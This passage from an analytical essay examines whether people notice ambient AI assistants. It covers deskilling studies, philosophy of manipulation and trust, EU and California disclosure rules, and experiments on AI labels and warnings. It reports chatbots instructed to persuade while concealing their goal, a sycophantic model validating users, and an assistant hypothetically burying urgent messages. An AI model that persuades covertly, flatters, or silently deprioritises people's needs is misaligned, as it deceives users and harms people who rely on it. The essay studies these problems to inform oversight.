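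There are other possible explanations. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study had no record of how long each examination took. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for proper trials.

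A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

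| Doctors | Before AI (*B*) | With AI (*A*) | Without AI, after exposure (*W*) | Loss of skill (*B* − *W*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 6.0 points |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 1.1 points |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | −4.4 points |

In the Norwegian trial, neither group's change between *B* and *W* was statistically significant. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain nearly vanished once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had done each examination, because some of those who found the fewest polyps did few examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning during the trial, which took them about two years on average, so practice might have masked some loss. The AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

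Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. The Polish system came on by itself, while the Norwegian doctors had to turn theirs on, a difference that may matter for ambient assistants. Perhaps people rely less on a tool they have to start themselves, though two studies with different equipment and patients can't establish that.

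### Regular days without the assistant

In a letter responding to the Polish study, with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply have moved their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this harmless as long as doctors can still cope when the AI is absent or wrong. They want hospitals to schedule regular periods of practice without AI, and to audit doctors' performance separately with and without it.

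The housing association could do something similar by turning off Ruth's assistant on one randomly chosen day a week. If she took twice as long over her mail but caught just as many urgent repairs, the association would know that she depended on the assistant for speed and not for judgement, and that she could manage during an outage. But one of the South Korean participants put work off until the study was over. If Ruth likewise left her difficult messages until the next day, her day without the assistant would look easier than it was.

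The main drawback of a day without AI is losing the assistant's help. Ruth's tenants might wait longer for a reply, but doctors could miss a diagnosis. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect that the true benefit is smaller, because doctors in the comparison groups may have got worse at working without AI. If they are right, a day without AI harms patients less than the trials suggest, but only if doctors practise enough to keep their skills.

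A day without the assistant is much less useful for finding bias. Ruth might read the message about the damp wall herself and send a surveyor at once, but she wouldn't know that the assistant would have ranked it nineteenth. Her employer could have the assistant rank the messages out of her sight, then compare its list with hers. That would show where they disagreed, but not who was right. Ruth's own sense of what is urgent may also have shifted after months of reading the assistant's lists. In the autocomplete experiments, people's opinions had shifted by the time they finished writing, and taking the tool away then didn't reverse the change.

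One day's mail is also a small sample. Suppose the assistant wrongly buries one message in 50, at random. The chance that a day with 26 messages includes at least one of these is

1 − 0.98²⁶ ≈ 0.41.

So on most days the comparison would turn up nothing, and if it did reveal a buried message, that would look like an isolated mistake. Somebody would have to compare the assistant's rankings across many inboxes to show that it regularly buries long messages, or messages from a particular group of tenants.

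## Does good oversight require noticing at all?

If only a comparison across many inboxes can show that an assistant buries long messages, it may not matter much whether Ruth notices her own assistant. She doesn't notice the pumps that bring water to her kitchen, and nobody thinks she should. Whether assistants are different depends on what is wrong with unnoticed influence and whether anyone else is checking it.

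### A cafeteria that changes for every customer

The philosopher Daniel Susser starts *Invisible Influence* (2019) with a well-known example from behavioural economics. People in a cafeteria tend to take the food at eye level, so whoever arranges the counter influences what they eat. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call the setting in which people make a decision a "choice architecture", and recommend designing it so that they choose well. Susser asks what would happen if the counter were arranged differently for each person. Websites and apps can already tailor choices in this way using data about each user, and Susser calls them "adaptive choice architectures".

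Susser also argues, as Weiser did, that people stop noticing a technology once they are used to it. When that technology selects and frames their options, Susser concludes, they become deeply susceptible to manipulation.

One of his examples is the exercise app Garmin Connect. When a user walked less than usual, the app showed a graph of the drop next to "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Another is Uber, which used to show its drivers a coloured map of demand with the exact extra fare in each area. In October 2015 it removed the fares and kept the colours. Susser argues that this exploited a habit drivers had formed when the map still included the fares. Uber is an odd example of invisibility, since drivers could presumably see that the numbers had gone, but it does show that people can keep a habit after losing the information that justified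 it.

For Susser, the basic harm of manipulation is to autonomy, the capacity to act for reasons one recognises and endorses. People who can't look after their own interests also tend to end up worse off. He leaves open whether hidden influence is still wrong when it benefits the person.

People who are susceptible to manipulation won't necessarily be manipulated, however, so Susser needs a reason to expect companies to take advantage. He points out that their interests often compete with their users', and that people are easily tempted when they expect to get away with something. Large teams build these systems, so perhaps no individual feels responsible for the effects. This argument is convincing for a company that sells sleep programmes, but less so for Ruth's mail assistant, whose maker gains nothing when a summary leaves out a child's asthma, though it may not lose anything either.

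### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser's argument relies on a definition of manipulation that he developed with Roessler and Nissenbaum. In *Online Manipulation* (2018), they hold that manipulation is at its core hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The target must be unaware of the influence and unable to discover it easily by trying. This separates manipulation from coercion, in which the victim is meant to notice the threat, as when a robber shows a gun.

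Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that some manipulation is open. In one of his examples, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York. She may know what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another, a woman called Zaire, who works in online marketing, starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is getting them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

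Klenk doesn't rely on examples alone, since someone could insist that the father is only pressuring his daughter. If manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim saw through it. Whether a car salesman was manipulating a customer would then depend on how alert the customer was, when it should depend on what the salesman did. Klenk also fears that defining manipulation as hidden would encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. That is a reasonable political concern, but it doesn't show that the definition is false.

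On Klenk's account, people act manipulatively when they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person a reason for it. He first called this "careless" influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested that manipulators were lazy. On this account, a phone notification is manipulative if its designers would have chosen it to get people to open the app even if it gave them no reason to do what it suggests.

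The two accounts lead to different conclusions about an assistant that is labelled but still persuasive, like the bookselling chatbot in which more than half of customers chose a sponsored book despite the "Sponsored" labels. If manipulation must be hidden, the chatbot manipulated the customers who didn't understand the labels, but perhaps not those who did. A defender of this view could answer that the labels revealed only the motive. Even customers who understood them probably didn't realise that the chatbot was describing the other books more flatly.

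On Klenk's account, the chatbot manipulated every customer, with or without a label. The researchers told it to promote books that software had picked at random, regardless of what the customer would enjoy, so its sales talk was indifferent to their reasons. This seems the better verdict, because the labels didn't change the chatbot's instructions. But Klenk accepts that a great deal of ordinary selling also counts as manipulation on his account, and that some manipulation is harmless, so calling an assistant manipulative doesn't settle whether anyone should stop it.

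It is also unclear whether manipulation always takes away people's autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy instead of inferring it from the definition of manipulation.

Ruth's summary may not be manipulation on either account. Klenk's requires someone to be aiming at a result, and as far as anyone knows, nobody wanted the tenant to wait six weeks, though his daughter is still breathing damp air. Overseers therefore have to look for harmful influence whether or not philosophers would call it manipulation. Zaire's case also suggests that noticing an influence and understanding it well may not be enough to resist it.

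### Why people have to stop asking

Noticing doesn't guarantee protection, and it also takes attention. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that because people have limited attention, they have to stop questioning many of the things they rely on. Philosophers usually describe trust as an attitude towards other people, such as believing that they mean well. Nguyen thinks there is another kind of trust, which is relying on something without asking whether it will work. People can trust a rope or the ground in this way, as well as other people.

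A nervous beginner halfway up a cliff relies on the rope as much as an expert does, but only the expert has stopped thinking about it and can concentrate on the climb. One way to train beginners is to have them climb slightly above their last anchor point and jump off repeatedly, until falling bores them. They may have known from the start that modern ropes hardly ever break, but the practice enables them to stop worrying about falling.

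Nguyen describes this trust as a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will do its job, along with a disposition to turn aside doubts about whether to accept it. Strong enough evidence can still make people reconsider. Nguyen compares this to a decision about where to have dinner, which people don't revisit every time their appetite changes slightly but do revisit if the restaurant catches fire. If people didn't treat some questions as settled, they could hardly finish a long piece of reasoning, because they would keep rechecking the earlier steps. Similarly, if Ruth reread every message to check its summary, the summaries would save her no time.

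Someone can trust a system in this way and still have serious doubts about it in general. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies the failings of human memory but never questions her own recollection of breakfast. Ruth could say in a survey that AI summaries often leave things out, then accept all twenty-six summaries the next morning. Her employer shouldn't take her general scepticism as a sign that she is checking them.

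This trust saves effort by removing checks, which also makes it dangerous. Nguyen and his spouse keep a shared shopping list in a Google document, and whichever of them is at the shop buys whatever is on it. This works well, but Google could change what they buy by adding or deleting an item. More generally, when people build a service into their thinking, the company that runs it can change it without their knowing. Nguyen calls people "technologically gullible" if they adopt every new technology in this way without considering what it might change. But thinking carefully before adopting an assistant protects Ruth only against problems with the version she considered, because she can't know what the company will change later.

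### Is the assistant part of Ruth's mind?

Some philosophers would say that a well-integrated tool ought to escape its user's notice. Their view grew out of the extended-mind thesis, which holds that the mind can include objects outside the body. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* explains the thesis with an example from Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga and Otto both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street, while Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in a notebook where he writes down what he learns. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind.

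One objection is that before Otto looks in his notebook, he believes only that the museum's address is in it, not that the museum is on 53rd Street. As Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022) recount in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, Clark replied that Otto consults the notebook automatically, much as Inga consults her memory. The notebook is "transparent" in use, in the same sense as the carpenter's hammer. Other philosophers have since made transparency a requirement for a tool to be part of the mind. On that view, constantly drawing Ruth's attention to her assistant would keep it from becoming part of her mind.

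Smart and colleagues argue that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to be part of its user's mind. Scientists in many fields, including astrophysics, have to decide whether something is a component of a mechanism or merely affects it from outside. Stars have no users, so astrophysicists can't use transparency to decide this. Smart and colleagues conclude that transparency can't be what makes something a component. A defender could say that minds are special because they involve experience, but would then have to explain why the experience of using a tool settles what the mind is made of. Even Clark has called such experience "no more than a clue".

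The view may also fit ambient assistants badly. White, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, consider homes and classrooms full of technology that learns about people in the background, with no explicit interface. They conclude that the traditional conditions for an extended mind, including transparency, are ill-suited to such places. Unlike Otto, who picks up a notebook he wrote himself, Ruth doesn't pick up anything, and the assistant writes the summaries.

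Even if the assistant counted as part of Ruth's mind, she would still have reasons to check it. People write down appointments because they know their memories are unreliable. The assistant's tendency to bury long messages would be Ruth's own tendency, and she would have more reason to correct it.

### The case for ignoring the tap

People drink tap water without testing it and board aircraft without looking at the engines. This is reasonable because laboratories test the water for contaminants that nobody could taste, and engineers check parts of the aircraft that passengers never see. A passenger who inspected the engines would probably find nothing and delay the flight. On this view, Ruth needs a good inspector, and it hardly matters whether she notices her assistant.

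The experiments on steering support this argument, because most people failed to spot a slant even when researchers asked them about it, and a warning often did little to protect them. It seems perverse to make oversight depend on users noticing what they usually miss. Nguyen's argument about limited attention also supports this view, since checking summaries takes time that Ruth could spend on tenants.

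Even Susser doesn't rely mainly on users for oversight. He wants designers to make their systems noticeable in some cases, but he also wants companies to disclose what their systems are for and how they work, and to have a strict duty to advance users' interests. Those last two demands apply whether or not anyone is paying attention. A duty to users would not be enough for Ruth's tenant, because he doesn't use the system. But Susser also cites the philosopher Robert Goodin's broader principle that anyone whose choices can harm another person's interests has a special responsibility to protect those interests, which would cover the tenant.

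The comparison with water and aircraft is strong, but less so when it comes to what inspectors would measure. A laboratory can compare the lead in a glass of water with a legal limit, but there is no legal limit on how far down the list an assistant may place a message about asthma.

Oversight is difficult partly because people disagree about what makes a good ranking. The housing association may want to close as many cases as possible, while the tenant wants someone to look at his wall. Inspection is still possible. Some water suppliers add fluoride to protect people's teeth, and some people object. A public body has to decide first whether fluoride should be added, but a laboratory can measure how much is in the water without settling that question. The housing association could rule that any message mentioning illness must rank among the top five, and an inspector could then test whether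 such messages do. Many errors need no ruling, because everyone agrees, for example, that a summary shouldn't name the wrong tenant.

Neighbours also get much the same water, so a few samples can represent a whole street. An assistant adapts to each user, so a good average may conceal a few very bad inboxes. Suppose inspectors find that assistants leave an important detail out of 2% of summaries. That could mean 2% for every user, or 20% for one user in ten and none for the rest, because with equal numbers of summaries

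0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0% = 2%.

Aircraft inspection suggests a partial answer, because engineers check every plane. Inspecting every assistant this way would mean looking through each person's mail, which many people would reasonably refuse.

Airlines also have a strong reason of their own to maintain their aircraft, because a crash is a public disaster for them. But when an assistant buries a message, the company that made the assistant may never find out.

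The most troubling difference is that an assistant might change the judgement people use to assess it. Drinking bad water doesn't make people like it, but if the assistant's lists gradually shift Ruth's own sense of what is urgent, she may tell an inspector that the ranking is excellent. No experiment has shown this. The autocomplete studies measured opinions on social questions, not people's standards for judging an assistant. Still, the possibility is serious enough that inspectors shouldn't rely on user satisfaction as evidence, particularly since trial users of the sycophantic ChatGPT update seemed to like it.

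### When it is reasonable not to notice

None of these differences means that Ruth has to watch everything her assistant does. They suggest that it is reasonable for her to ignore one of its jobs if:

- somebody independent of the company tests that job against a standard set in advance;
- the tests cover users like her, as well as people such as her tenants who never see the assistant;
- the company has to repeat the tests when it makes a substantial change;
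- the testers have evidence of quality besides the approval of people who use the assistant every day;
- people who suffer from a mistake can get it put right before it does serious harm.

These conditions matter more as the stakes rise. Hardly anyone needs music playlists to be inspected. Ruth can also safely ignore automatic spelling corrections, because they rarely do much harm and her readers can usually see what she meant. But the ranking of repair requests currently fails most of the conditions. There is no agreed standard, the model can change without notice, and the tenant can't complain about the ranking because he or she doesn't know it exists.

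Where the conditions fail, Ruth doesn't have to be suspicious of every summary. Nguyen describes a neutral state between trust and distrust, in which someone relies on a thing but readily questions it when anything seems odd. He walks hiking paths this way, paying attention to a bumpy patch but not examining every step. Ruth could rely on most summaries of tenants' messages and open the original whenever a single line replaces four paragraphs. This would take her a few minutes a day, and she would have found out about the asthma.

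The comparison with water weakens the first of the three premises behind the worry about oversight, that users correct an assistant's influence only if they suspect something is wrong with it. It doesn't affect the other two, since people who drink tap water have stopped noticing the system that supplies it and seldom suspect anything. The first premise can still be literally true, because an inspector isn't a user, but the worry is serious only if almost nobody besides users makes corrections. Where independent inspection meets the conditions above, an assistant's mistakes can be found and corrected without Ruth suspecting anything. No such inspection exists yet for the ranking of her tenants' messages, so the worry still applies there.

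## Do labels and warnings restore users' oversight?

Nobody inspects the ranking of Ruth's messages yet, so any correction has to come from her or her tenants. A label is the cheapest way to help them, because putting "AI summary" above a line of text costs a company almost nothing. Lawmakers in Europe and California have already made some labels compulsory. Companies can use labels to disclose that AI is present, that it made a particular judgement, or that it may be changing what people think or do. The laws mostly cover the presence of AI, although the worry about oversight is mostly about its influence.

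### What companies have to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and imposes four disclosure duties. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, imposes another for companion chatbots. None of these duties requires a company to disclose which way its AI might sway someone.

| Rule | What it requires | Presence of AI | Source of a given item | Influence |
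|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Notice to people who interact directly with an AI system | Yes | Yes, for its replies | No |
| Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Only with a detector | Only with a detector | No |
| Article 50(3) | Notice to people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Yes | No | No |
| Article 50(4) | Labels on deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest | Yes | Yes | No |
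| SB 243 | Notice that a companion chatbot is not human | Yes | Yes, for its replies | No |

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which don't bind the courts, Article 50(1) covers only systems capable of a two-way exchange with a person. That excludes spam filters, recommender systems, transcription tools, text auto-completion, and decision-support systems that show people an output but don't let them respond. So the slanted autocomplete tools that shifted people's opinions in experiments would not have needed a notice under Article 50(1).

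If Ruth's housing association were in Dublin, her sorted list and one-line summaries would probably fall outside Article 50(1). Even if they didn't, an exception covers obvious uses of AI, and the European Commission gives the example of an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. The tenant wouldn't get a notice either if Ruth had "properly reviewed" the AI's reply before sending it. The Commission warns companies in its guidelines not to avoid disclosure just because a human could have reviewed the text. Ruth changed one word and never opened the tenant's message, so a court might have to decide whether she properly reviewed the reply.

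The guidelines are stricter about agents that contact people directly. If Muse emails a plumber, it should disclose that it is an AI and say whom it is acting for. It should also identify itself to its user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back. But the user is already paying attention to the assistant at those steps, and the guidelines don't require it to give notice of the sorting it does in between.

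Article 50(2) requires machine-readable marks, which are meant more for software than for readers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add them to the output of systems that were already on the market. Ruth can't see the marks, but researchers and regulators with the right tools can detect them. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* sets out ways to comply with this duty and the one on deepfakes and published text, but it doesn't cover the notices that Article 50(1) requires. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July.

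Another part of the AI Act might eventually help the tenant. Organisations that use "high-risk" AI to make or help make decisions about people will have to inform those people. But the European Union has postponed this duty until December 2027 at the earliest, and ranking repair requests probably would not count as high-risk.

California's law is narrower. As passed in 2025, it requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable person might mistake a companion chatbot for a human, and reminders at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. It exempts bots used only for productivity or customer service, so it wouldn't cover Ruth's assistant.

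### Telling people what they already know

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the kind of notice Article 50 requires in the last week of July, days before the article took effect. The researchers asked 1,500 British adults to talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. Participants knew the chatbot represented a campaign for the policy. The researchers had instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. One group saw no label, while another saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it.

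Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group without a label and by 13.1 points in the group with one. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 3.7 points between the groups as negligible, and their results ruled out a larger difference.

People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it correctly. But it gave them no new information, because 98% or 99% of people in every group said they had talked with an AI chatbot. In the group without a label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

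This result therefore applies best to chatbots, which people recognise easily. The tenant doesn't know that software drafted Ruth's reply, so a line disclosing it would tell him something the participants already knew. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise caution that their experiment can't show whether labels help in feeds, where people may not know who or what produced a post.

### A warning about flattery

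A label can also warn people about how an AI system behaves. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. The 2,610 participants had each been in a dispute with someone they knew, for example over leaving a person out. Each discussed the dispute with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

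One group saw no banner above the chat. A second saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw one that warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. The table gives each banner's effect size (*d*) compared with no banner.

| Outcome | AI notice | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
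|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

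The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure. Both warnings that the chatbot might flatter users made people trust it less and feel less inclined to return to it. But neither warning had a statistically significant effect on how sure people were that they were right, or on how willing they were to apologise or make amends (last two rows).

Even the effects on trust were small. For the flattery warning, a *d* of −0.18 means that a randomly chosen person who saw no banner would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who saw the warning about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

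Ibrahim and colleagues describe a gap between how people perceive the AI and how it influences them. The evidence for this gap is weaker than their paper's title suggests. The longer warning's effect on people's belief that they were right (−0.09) was not significant, but it was nearly as large as the significant effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11). The 95% confidence interval for the −0.09 runs from −0.20 to +0.02, so the warning may still produce a reduction of at least 0.15, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth caring about. The result for repairing the conflict is clearer, at least for the longer warning, because the interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

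They offer three possible reasons why the warnings didn't do more. Flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, while a warning affects only their deliberate assessment of the chatbot. This explanation fits the data best, because neither warning changed how understood people felt. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that it is happening to them. Finally, a warning may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which can make them rely on it more. That seems less likely here, since the warnings lowered trust, although someone could trust a chatbot less and still feel confident of spotting its flattery.

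### Warned writers who didn't edit

Ruth's assistant also writes in her name, so it can change how others see her. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then produced its own version of each paragraph, and the writers edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

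The AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Most writers disliked the idea of AI making them look more extreme. But writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and they preferred the AI paragraphs to their own 63% of the time.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 669 new writers to find out whether writers were unaware of these effects. Some of them had to acknowledge a pop-up before they edited the AI's paragraph, and again before they chose between the two versions. One group read a warning that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Another read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and a third read about all four effects.

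None of the pop-ups significantly changed how often writers edited or preferred the AI paragraphs. Writers who saw no pop-up edited 23.1% of these paragraphs and preferred them 57.8% of the time. Each pop-up group had fewer than 200 writers, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people accept the AI's text. Their conclusion holds for ignorance about AI writing in general, but a writer who knows that AI tends to exaggerate still doesn't know whether it has exaggerated in a particular paragraph. The effect is on how strangers read the text, which the writer can't observe. Similarly, if Ruth saw a pop-up warning that AI summaries tend to leave things out, she still wouldn't know that this one had left out the asthma.

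Changing the AI's output worked better than warning its users. In another experiment, the researchers had the model write several versions of each paragraph. They used two other models to predict how extreme each version and the writer's own text would seem, then chose the version closest to the writer's text on that measure. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph only 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%, partly, it seems, because the change also made them sound less confident and less clear. A company that made this change would risk losing customers who couldn't see its benefit.

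### A disclosure that halved persuasion

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study saw the same AI label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions: the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and the order to conceal its goal. Their support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

People who saw a label argued back more in their minds than people who saw none, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They wrote slightly more messages, so they hadn't cut the conversation short.

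Some of the reduction may reflect what people were willing to admit. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may not want to report that it succeeded. People may also have discounted everything the chatbot told them instead of judging its arguments well. It argued with facts and evidence, and the experiment didn't test whether people rejected its weak arguments more often than its good ones.

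The card described what this chatbot was doing, for whom and how, while the flattery warning mentioned something the chatbot *may* do. That difference is a more obvious explanation than timing for why the card worked when other warnings didn't. The flattery warning stayed on the screen for the whole conversation, and the writers' pop-ups appeared just before each decision.

Fact-checking labels on social media are similarly specific. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that these labels reduce belief in false posts and sharing of them. Each label concerns a single claim, and the reader can respond by not sharing it. But someone who reads that a chatbot may be too agreeable has to work out which of its replies were, and what an honest friend would have told them.

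However, disclosing a specific motive isn't always enough. In the bookselling experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning about promotion combined with "Sponsored" labels didn't clearly reduce persuasion. The labels identified the promoted books but not the chatbot's sales methods. People may also mind a hidden motive less when choosing a novel than when forming a political opinion.

Disclosing a chatbot's instructions also helps only if the company is honest about them. A campaign that revealed its chatbot's real instructions would lose about half of its persuasive effect and some public goodwill. It could avoid both losses by publishing harmless-sounding instructions instead. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

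Ruth's assistant poses a harder problem because there may be nothing to reveal. As far as anyone knows, nobody instructed it to put long messages near the bottom of the list. If its maker published every instruction, Ruth would learn only that it was supposed to put urgent messages first. Somebody would have to find the bias before anyone could warn her about it.

### The same label every morning

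Each of these experiments took place in a single sitting, but Ruth would see a label on her summaries every working day. People respond less and less to something they encounter repeatedly without consequence, an effect psychologists call habituation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that habituation could weaken even their more effective disclosure.

Older research on computer security suggests that habituation to warnings can begin very quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better. But a brain scan can't show whether people stopped heeding the warnings, and an AI label on a summary is far less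 alarming than a message about a virus.

People can also miss a signal from the start because they are busy with something else. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff et al., 2015) tested whether people notice the small light that shows when a laptop's webcam is recording. Only 45% noticed it while working on the computer, and 5% while doing a task on paper. A larger indicator on the screen raised these figures to 93% and 59%, so better design helps, but about four in ten of the people working on paper still missed it. An ambient assistant does much of its work while its user is looking elsewhere, so the paper task may be the closer comparison.

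The European Commission calls this problem "banner blindness". Its guidelines advise that one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but recommend reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice, or where users need to keep control of an agent's actions. This is a sensible compromise, but a notice on the first day can't help Ruth spot a faulty summary three months later.

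A label on every summary wouldn't help her do that either, for the same reason that a sparkle icon on every button doesn't. Suppose 2 summaries in every 100 leave out something important. If all 100 carry the label "AI summary", then 2% of the labelled summaries are faulty, exactly the same as without labels. If the label appeared on only ten summaries, and one of the two faulty ones was among them, then

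1 ÷ 10 = 10%

of the labelled summaries would be faulty, and Ruth would have good reason to open those ten messages. But the other faulty summary would now be among the 90 without a label, where she might trust it more than before.

### What a label is for

Most of this evidence concerns one purpose of labels, which is to help people resist influence. The plain notice that the law requires didn't help people do this in either experiment that tested it, and general warnings did little better. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions was the only approach that clearly reduced persuasion, and just one experiment has tested it.

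Labels can also help people decide whether to deal with an AI system. They are a reasonable first step towards consent, since nearly everyone in the British experiment remembered the label. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required people to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, so they couldn't measure how many would have refused to talk to it. Consent also requires an alternative. If the tenant learned that AI sorts repair requests, he would still need his wall repaired and would have only one landlord to ask.

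The evidence is a little better on whether warnings help people choose between products. People who saw the flattery warnings said they were less inclined to use the chatbot again, with effects of 0.15 and 0.11, but this was only a stated intention. In the pop-up experiment, writers actually chose between the AI's text and their own, and the pop-ups didn't change what they chose. Ruth didn't pick her assistant, so a warning about its weaknesses would be more useful to the manager who buys it.

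None of these experiments tested whether labels help people complain, but there is good reason to think they could. A label has to catch Ruth's attention every morning to help her resist the assistant's influence, but it can support a complaint as long as it is there when someone with a grievance looks for it. Suppose the reply to the tenant had ended with "Drafted by AI from a summary of your message." He might well have skipped that line when the email arrived. If his daughter then had an asthma attack in the fourth week of waiting, he would probably reread the email and know to ask what the summary had left out.

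## Can interfaces keep AI visible when it matters?

A label on every summary may help the tenant complain later, but it gives Ruth no reason to open one message rather than another. An interface could be more selective by varying its salience, or how strongly it draws attention to AI mediation at a given moment. Ruth might then see a plain line of text for a routine message and something harder to ignore for the one about the damp wall. Designers have mostly tried to do this by showing people where a system is likely to fail, or by making them think before they get the AI's answer.

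### Beautiful seams

Mark Weiser, who wanted computers to disappear from attention, also advocated systems with "beautiful seams". A seam is a place where the parts of a system join imperfectly, such as a corner of a house that the Wi-Fi doesn't reach. In 2003, Matthew Chalmers and Ian MacColl built on this remark to help develop seamful design, which shows users selected joins, limits or uncertainties of a system instead of hiding them all. According to *Undoing Seamlessness* (2022), Chalmers and colleagues explored the idea in systems including wearable computers, navigation and games.

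The classic example is a map of the Wi-Fi signal in a building. Someone who knows the signal is weak in the back bedroom can make a video call from the kitchen. The map helps people work around the problem without fixing the signal or explaining how radio works.

In "Beautiful Seams" (2019), Sarah Inman and David Ribes reject the idea that seamless design is bad and that designers should reveal as much as they can. *PatchLens* (2026), a study of how to explain language models to non-experts, summarises them as arguing that no system reveals everything, so designers always have to choose which parts to open and which to leave closed. The Wi-Fi map would be worse if it also showed the router's settings. By the same reasoning, a tidy list of one-line summaries results from many decisions about what to hide, and a log of everything the assistant did wouldn't necessarily be better.

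### Finding the seams in a mail assistant

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for making these choices in AI systems. XAI stands for explainable AI, which tries to show people why a system produced a result. The paper defines a seam as a mismatch between what designers assumed and the conditions in which people use the system.

In one example, a loan officer named Nadia uses software that rejects Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. The software lists the factors behind its decision, and none looks wrong to her. But the software was last updated in 2020, when applicants could have only three active loans. The rules have allowed five since 2021, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew the software was out of date, she could send the application for manual review.

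The method starts with designers imagining what could go wrong. Ruth's assistant, for example, might put an urgent message near the bottom of the list with a harmless-looking summary.

Next, they ask what they would do if they wanted this to happen. Ehsan and colleagues borrowed this trick from failure analysis in fields such as nuclear engineering, because people find it easier to plan a failure than to predict one. The designers go through six stages in the system's life and write down each seam as a gap between expectation and reality. For Ruth's assistant, the result might look like this:

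| Stage | Expectation | Possible reality |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | People put their main point first | Tenants often lead up to it |
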